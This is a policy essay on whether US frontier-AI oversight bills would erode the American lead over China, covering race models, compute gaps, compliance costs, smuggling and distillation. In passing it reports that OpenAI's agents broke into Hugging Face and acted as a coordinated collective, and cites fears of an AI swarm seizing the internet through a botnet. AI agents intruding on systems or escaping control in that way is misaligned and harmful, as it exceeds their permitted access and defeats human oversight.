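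The argument from public trust is weaker. IFP cites a Gallup poll in which a supermajority of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, and reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least dozens of projects in the first quarter of 2026. IFP fears that a public alarmed by AI will demand much cruder measures than audits. That could happen, but an audit of catastrophic risk would not reassure people who oppose data centers because of electricity bills or noise.

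IFP argues that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with better protection against copying, might in the best case extend the US lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. American companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to safety research and commercial products. But a longer lead over China doesn't let any single company slow down, because its nearest rival is usually another American company. Export controls would therefore need to come with a domestic rule or an agreement among the companies. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for managing very rapid progress, but it doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them.

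Restraint works only if China reciprocates and each side can check on the other. Most people who want a pause accept this. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post, points out that even Pause AI, the most extreme group it discusses, asks mainly for an international treaty that China would also sign. The objection that China would keep going therefore doesn't apply to what most of them propose, unless nobody could verify the agreement. Verification is far from ready. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for checking how a rival uses its AI chips. Without that technology, governments would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers.

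### Houchin in June and in July

In June Houchin supported the draft Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years. She said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws, and that such laws would do little to improve consumer protection, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

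By 23 July, Houchin was a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Houchin said that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret, and that innovation and guardrails were "both necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

In June she cited China as a reason to have fewer laws, and in July she cited it as a reason to pass one. The two positions are consistent, because someone can believe that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and that one good set, applied only to the largest developers, would help them. Her policy changed less than her emphasis, since both texts contained federal duties and overrode some state laws.

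The two arguments lead to different positions on a bill that provides federal oversight but lets states go further, as Rep. Lori Trahan's November revision does. A legislator persuaded mainly by the July argument could accept that bill, but one persuaded mainly by the June argument would expect it to bring back the fifty state rulebooks. Houchin had apparently not joined the revision by early December, though she may have had other reasons.

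Trahan makes a more modest claim than Houchin. She said in July that the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Her claim is that oversight does no harm in the race, whereas Houchin thinks America needs oversight to win. Trahan's claim is easier to defend because it requires only that the duties impose little burden.

### What tiered oversight answers

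Tiered oversight is partly a response to the objection that regulation would hurt the US in its race with China. In his order, Trump complains that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". Rep. Scott Franklin, another Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied in effect that start-ups would have no requirements to meet. He wants smaller innovators to spend their time building technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

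This argument works well, but only within limits. If America's advantage comes from thousands of start-ups that build on other companies' models, the bill barely affects that advantage.

But the bill does cover the companies most likely to build a better model than China's. If its duties slow them down, exempting everybody else won't help. The exemption doesn't fully protect start-ups either, since they depend on the large developers' models. If a government review delays OpenAI's next model by two months, the start-ups that use it wait two months as well.

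Tiers also don't constrain Chinese laboratories, since an American law is hard to enforce against them. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act therefore also need to argue either that its duties take a large developer very little time or that the safety they bring is worth the time lost.

### Four different races

"The AI race" can mean a race for the best model, customers, military power or superintelligence, and AI rules affect each of these races differently.

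The most familiar race is to build the best model. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance", and its first section calls for the United States to have the most powerful AI systems in the world. Delays to training matter a great deal in this race, but a duty to report accidents matters much less because engineers can keep training models while lawyers write the report.

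The White House plan also sets a goal of American leadership in applying AI, which is a race for adoption. In November two senior House Republicans urged Trump to back low-cost American models because Chinese ones were becoming dominant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Customers care about price, reliability and whether they can download and adapt a model. Six weeks of testing for one very expensive model would make little difference to them, but broad rules covering cheap open models would affect them much more.

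Military use is a separate issue. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, who said in June that China "will buy what it can and steal the rest", and that its AI buildup fuels its military. His bill is meant to stop Chinese access to advanced chips through American cloud services. A safety review before public release need not slow the Pentagon, because the armed forces could get the model while the review was still going on.

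The race to superintelligence is the one in which the country that comes second might never catch up. If the first country to get there could dominate all the others, even a one-month lead might matter. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites this as an example of official support for racing. But an accident would also be worst in the race to superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system.

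Using evidence about one race to make a claim about another causes confusion. For example, the popularity of cheap Chinese models with American businesses is good evidence about the race for adoption, but very weak evidence about whether China is close to superintelligence or trying to reach it first.

### When a delay is worth accepting

A short inequality captures the trade-off. A delay is worth accepting when

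Δp × A > Δq × R

Here Δp is how much the delay reduces the probability of a catastrophic accident, A is the loss from such an accident, Δq is how much the delay raises the probability that the rival wins, and R is the loss if the rival wins.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accident would cost $20 trillion and a Chinese victory $10 trillion. Suppose also that an extra month of testing would cut the risk of an accident from 2% to 1.5% but raise the chance of a Chinese victory by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit of the delay is 0.005 × $20 trillion, or $100 billion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $10 trillion, or $20 billion, so the delay is well worth it.

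Suppose the delay lasts a year, which is longer than the US lead over China. It halves the risk of an accident, from 2% to 1%, but raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 10 points. The benefit is $200 billion and the cost is $1 trillion. Even if the delay removed the whole 2% risk, the benefit would be only $400 billion, so the delay is a bad idea.

Someone who thinks the risk of an accident is 20% would reach the opposite conclusion about that year of delay. Halving that risk is worth 0.1 × $20 trillion, or $2 trillion, which is twice the cost. Two people who agree completely about China can still disagree about a delay because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

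Most of the race arguments are claims about one or two of these terms. The administration thinks rules raise Δq a lot and that Δp is small. Opponents of state laws think duplicate paperwork raises Δq without affecting Δp. IFP wants export controls because a longer lead reduces Δq for any given delay. Supporters of a verified agreement want to bring Δq close to zero by having both countries slow down together. Δq could be negative for a rule that protects model weights, since such a rule makes a Chinese victory less likely.

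The inequality leaves out the benefits that a delay would postpone, such as new medicines, whose value belongs on the right-hand side. It also leaves out the risk of an accident if the other country gets there first. If a Chinese laboratory would take fewer precautions than an American one, R should include the accident it might cause. Including it strengthens the case against slowing down alone and for slowing down together.

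### Why racers cut corners

The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each side responds to the other. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by skimping on safety. They looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

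In the simplest version, two teams each know the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by *g*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and its speed is its ability minus *s*. The faster team wins, and its *s* is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by the other team at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

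The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *g*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *g*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). So it will try to overtake when *s* − *g* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore *g*/*e*, or 1 if *g*/*e* is greater than 1.

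With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an even chance of causing a disaster. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25. If the gap doubles to 0.4 instead, the leader can choose complete safety.

This result supports both IFP's argument for a longer lead and the argument for reducing hostility, but it also shows how the two aims can conflict. If chip controls doubled both the gap and the enmity, the ratio of gap to enmity (*g*/*e*) would stay the same, and the leader would be no more careful than before. The model can't be used to estimate how much controls would increase enmity, which is a question for people who study China.

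*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The finding about teams also applies within the United States, where about five frontier laboratories compete. Holding back one Chinese laboratory would still leave the American ones racing each other.

The paper's most surprising result is that teams in its model take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities. This is a reason for some caution about publishing detailed comparisons of American and Chinese AI models. It is a much weaker objection to inspections under a treaty, because the teams in the paper's model can't make agreements, and inspections are useful mainly for enforcing them.

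The model also assumes that whoever comes first gets something transformative. This makes it a fairly good fit for a race to superintelligence but a bad fit for a race to sell office software, where customers can switch to a competitor the next year.

### Criticism of race rhetoric

Researchers were worried about talk of an AI race well before the current bills. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) draws on a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned that the narrative of a race carries risks even if no race is happening. Developers who believe they are in a race start to see ethical considerations as obstacles, and they become less likely to take precautions or talk to their counterparts abroad.

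Later critics focus more on politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) contends that the arms-race frame limits governments' ambitions at home and reduces international efforts to toothless statements of principle. The paper finds that policymakers and industry leaders in both China and the United States use the frame this way.

A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race for global dominance in significant respects "a fiction". The critic thinks that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, that many of the people who promote them profit through investments or looser regulation, and that the actual race is mostly among American companies. *Against racing to AGI* gives an example of a company using the story. OpenAI has opposed rules on the use of copyrighted material by arguing that they would hurt America in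 the race with China.

Self-interest is a good reason to check a claim but doesn't make it false. Calling the race a "fiction" also looks too strong by late 2026. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the Chinese government has rejected calls to slow down, and that new models from companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI have narrowed the gap with the best American ones. The two countries are plainly competing to build good models, but it is much less clear whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence, and the critics may well be right on that narrower point.

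The critics' most important worry is that talk of a race could cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep saying that it is. The warning is plausible but hard to test, because Chinese leaders would have commercial and military reasons to invest in AI whatever American politicians said.

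In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in supporting export controls but doubts that an "aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes.

### The September calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had behaved at Hugging Face like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

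Amodei proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

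In an essay, the head of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in AI development, but said American companies should slow down only as far as their lead allows, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of somebody else's. Two days before the essay, Anthropic had reported that actors linked to Alibaba used 151 million exchanges with Claude to try to copy its abilities.

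Amodei's plan combines IFP's argument with the argument for restraint. It is consistent with a May paper in which Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. His willingness to give up some of the lead for safety is new.

Other executives quickly agreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk said that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. The Pacing the Frontier statement in July was less definite, and Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

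Trump replied the next day, during a visit to Ireland. He said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. He also said "we can put guardrails", but complained that "negative forces" were raising the subject. On 14 September he called the concerns a hoax and said robots were not going to take over the world.

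China matters less in this reply than it seems to. Amodei had already proposed slowing down only as far as the American lead allows, so pointing out that America is ahead doesn't answer him. The main disagreement is about the risk of an accident. If that risk is close to zero, as Trump's remark about robots implies, then Δp is also close to zero, and no delay is worthwhile even if China gave up AI. Trump also left room for some rules, and sixteen days later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six AI companies.

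Sacks instead attacked the executives' motives. He suspected them of seeking regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals, and told the executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He is right that a company can hold back a model by itself, as OpenAI did later that month. But this doesn't solve the collective action problem that Schiff described, which is why Amodei asked for coordination.

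Other Republicans were less dismissive. Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council called Amodei's moves "pretty sensible". House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, but wanted industry leaders to meet and agree on safeguards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

The Chinese response shows how hard it is to ask for restraint and tighter chip controls at the same time. According to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times likened Amodei's essay to a Cold War manual and saw it as an attempt to contain Chinese AI. Amodei told CBS that the hardest dilemma in his plan was what to do if China refused to slow down.

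Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that experts doubted the two leaders would agree to a slowdown at their summit, scheduled for 24 September. China's refusal is strong evidence against a mutual slowdown any time soon, but weaker evidence about what China might accept in a negotiation, because the offer in Amodei's essay combined slower American progress with continued limits on China's access to chips. IFP suggests starting with a much smaller request, that the two governments use their talks on AI risk to draft guidelines for managing rapid progress and to discuss which verification methods each would trust. Neither requires anyone to slow down first.

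## Whether oversight would cost the United States its lead

The argument against oversight based on the race with China relies on two assumptions, that the American lead is short and that rules on the largest developers would use up much of it. Good evidence supports the first assumption, but the evidence for the second is much weaker. Most duties in the July FRONTIER Act would probably delay a developer by days, while limits on development itself could cause delays of months.

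### How far ahead the American models are

Researchers usually measure the lead by finding out when an American model first reached a Chinese model's test score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, and CAISI (2026) did it in April for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own tests. Others compare closed models with downloadable, open-weight ones, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the lag in days. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, scores models on office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and reports the difference in points.

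| Source | Comparison | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | 46 points against 58 |

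All five put an American model in front. The main dissent is Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). But Rogelberg (2026) reported that this finding rests on Arena scores, which come from users voting between two models' answers. If both models can handle most of the questions, the votes will hide a large difference on hard ones.

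Test results for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, vary widely with the choice of test. When Kimi came out in July, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in Arena's tests of web-page coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the race as reset overnight. But Kimi beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

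A week later, government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers ran only a few evaluations and called their results preliminary, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

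A gap in months can also be misleading. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. But it also found that the best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. A four-month lag measures how much earlier American labs reached the same score, not how long Chinese labs will take to match today's best American model.

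Changes to the tests can also affect the gap. In October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that most of it used private questions or answers, and the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Part of the change may be because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, but the new index also covers different subjects. The gap later widened to 18 points, which is better evidence of a growing lead. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

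All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The two-month estimate is one analyst's guess, though a reasonable one. Sacks's figure of six to nine months therefore looks about right for general ability, though individual Chinese models sometimes get closer.

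### What the paperwork would cost

Nobody seems to have published an official or academic estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the federal bills would cost a frontier developer, even though opponents of the bills rely heavily on cost arguments. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. Companies would therefore bear much of the expense even without the laws, so the added cost is smaller than the total cost of compliance.

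A developer that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion spending threshold would spend about $330 million a year on AI. If it needed ten compliance staff at $500,000 each and a $2 million audit, it would pay $7 million a year, or about 2% of its AI spending. A developer at the $10 billion threshold would spend ten times as much on AI. If it needed forty staff at the same rate and paid $10 million for its auditor and licensed verifier, compliance would cost $30 million a year, or 0.9%. These compliance figures are guesses, but even if they were ten times too low, the smaller developer would spend only about a fifth of its AI budget on compliance.

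It is possible to turn that money into time, very roughly. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, then giving up a share *f* of American computing power would cost

13 × log(1 / (1 − *f*)) / log 16 months.

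If every American lab cut its computing by 2% to pay for compliance, the lead would shrink by about three days. This estimate leaves out staff time, which may matter more than the lost computing. A senior researcher who spends a week on a risk assessment loses a week of research, and no one has measured how often that would happen.

Disclosure could also help Chinese labs by revealing how American labs work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, think this concern is manageable because labs in both countries probably already understand most of the industry's general technical measures. They make an exception for new breakthroughs, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information about managing risk. The FRONTIER Act's public reports mostly contain that kind of information, and the bill allows redactions.

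### When a 30-day review would slow research

The July FRONTIER Act doesn't require a government review before release. The June executive order invites a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and the MONITOR Act would require approval. Whether a review slows research depends on when it happens.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March. Its engineers start using the model that day to help design the next one, which they begin training on 1 June. Meanwhile, the developer tests the first model for two months and releases it on 1 May.

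| Timing of the 30-day review | Engineers start using the model | Public release | Next training run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 1 March | 1 May | 1 June |
| From 1 April, during the company's own tests | 1 March | 1 May | 1 June |
| From 1 May, after the company's own tests | 1 March | 31 May | 1 June |
| From 1 March, before any internal use | 31 March | 1 May | As late as 1 July |

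Customers wait an extra month if the review starts only when the company is ready to sell, but the next training run still begins on time. Research slows only if engineers have to wait for the review before using the new model, as they would under the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment. Even then, the delay would be less than 30 days if they could do some of the design work with an older model. The last row assumes the company may run its own safety tests during the government's review. Otherwise, the release would be delayed too.

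A review before release could still slow research indirectly. Officials might find a flaw that takes weeks of retraining to fix, or they might need help from engineers who are designing the next model. The company would also lose a month of revenue, some of which would have paid for computing.

Since GPT-4, no model has topped Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, so an American company that had to wait thirty days while its American rivals didn't could lose a third of its time in the lead. This is a good reason to apply the same review to every frontier developer. There is less reason to fear that the delay would help China, because Chinese labs learn from American models after their release and would also have to start a month later. ChinaTalk concludes that longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it.

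### Limits on development itself

The race argument is much stronger against rules that restrict training or automated research. According to the same formula, giving up a quarter of American computing power would shorten the lead by about six weeks, and giving up half would shorten it by a little over three months. That is a serious loss from a lead of around seven months, but it would not eliminate the lead.

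ChinaTalk similarly concludes that the United States would lose a sizable part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it. It adds that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, since Chinese labs copy American models, buy training data after the price has dropped, and use methods that American labs have already shown to work. Chinese labs would get less of this help if American labs slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that without it, Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind.

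The estimate could be badly wrong if AI systems began to do most AI research. A lab that automated its research first might quickly gain a large lead, so a small head start could matter far more than it has so far. No one knows how much a cap on automated research would slow an American lab. IFP found only limited evidence on whether today's partial automation has sped up AI progress.

### American progress since January

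SB 53, a disclosure law, has been in force since January 2026, and American developers have not visibly slowed down. The best score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 58 in late October to 65 in November. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS) reports that in one week that month, Anthropic took first place on the index from Google, Meta released a very cheap model, and OpenAI gave a specialised hacking model to approved customers.

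This does not prove that the law had no effect, because all the leading American labs do business in California and there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. AI tools and training methods improved throughout the year, which could have hidden a small slowdown. Some of the models released early in the year also came from work that began before the law took effect.

The record also does not show what effect stricter rules would have. SB 53 mostly requires documents, many of which companies already produced voluntarily. The clearest government interruption of the year, the nineteen-day withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, came from an export-control order, not from any AI statute.

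### What China requires of its developers

China regulates its own AI companies, though mostly for different reasons. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies whose services to the public could influence opinion to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. The measures ban content that threatens state power or national unity, as well as more familiar kinds of banned content, such as discriminatory material. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should check at least 1,000 of a model's answers and find at least 90% acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

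In practice, this works somewhat like a release licence for public chatbots. But the measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little to slow training or internal use. A voluntary framework from September 2025 covers loss of control over AI, but the binding rules focus much more on content than on catastrophic risk.

It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the rules, because the regulator's lists of completed filings don't show how long companies waited or how many gave up. ChinaTalk's evidence that Chinese labs rush to release their models suggests that the process doesn't usually delay them for long. The claim that China leaves its developers unregulated is therefore false, but there is little evidence that China makes them manage catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act would.

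### Chips and smuggling

Computing power probably affects the lead much more than compliance does. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. It expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this can't make up for missing chips.

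Smuggling has reduced the American advantage. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because smugglers don't report their shipments. Trade records give the estimate some support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. By the formula above, losing a third of their computing power would set Chinese labs back by almost two months.

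Legal sales could matter about as much. Lau and colleagues report that, as of May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each were about as powerful as an H100, they would add roughly 44% to the computing power that Epoch's estimate implies China had at the end of 2025, and cut the American lead by about seven weeks. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Still, those approvals alone could have shortened the lead by many times the three days estimated for compliance.

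The government has recently moved the other way. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers, and Congress is considering tighter controls in the annual defense bill. The effects may take time to appear in the best Chinese models. As RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains, export controls have more effect on a whole AI industry than on any single training run. A company short of chips can still train one very good model, but it will have fewer chips left to run experiments and serve customers.

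### Copying and theft

Chinese labs also gain from unauthorised distillation of American models. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to do this. American companies have an interest in making such accusations, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, also found descriptions of the practice in Chinese academic and industry papers.

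The number of months that copying takes off the US lead is much less certain. IFP estimates about six and a half, according to ChinaTalk, or half of the lead that computing power alone would give. This estimate rests on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a blog post on a Chinese model, doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese labs keep up.

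Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. This may soon allow a better test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as IFP thinks, and copiers don't get around the defences, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027.

Theft of model weights could do more damage than copying, because a thief who took the weights of an unreleased model would have that model at once. No one has publicly measured how likely such theft is, so nobody knows how much of the lead the FRONTIER Act's security duty would protect.

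### American companies that use Chinese models

American businesses already use many Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted them, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

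In a report on 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this trend a security risk, according to The Record. They warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the country to build up American open models.

In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many models, were Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Usage on one marketplace may not represent American business as a whole, and it doesn't directly measure revenue. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

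Frontier oversight would barely change price competition with Chinese models. When Businessweek had several models build the same online coffee shop, the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with China's Kimi K3. If Anthropic passed on a 2% compliance cost in full, its price for the job would rise to about $50.
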